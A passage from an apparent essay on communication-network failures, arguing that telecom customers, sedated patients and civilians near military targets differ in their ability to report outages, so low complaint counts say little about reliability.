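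Finally, the networks differ in whether the people affected can complain. Optus learned of its failure from customers and an ambulance service, and in September 2026 an Australian Senate inquiry recommended automatic compensation for people affected by outages, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands*. Electricity customers can usually complain to a regulator. A sedated patient can't report that an alarm went unanswered, and the family may never learn that the network was responsible.

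Civilians near a military target are the least able to complain, because they may be dead and survivors have no access to the message logs. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that a hospital or defence network is working well. Hospitals could compare every death on a monitored ward with the network's alarm records. Armed forces could check after each strike whether any warning was still waiting to be sent.
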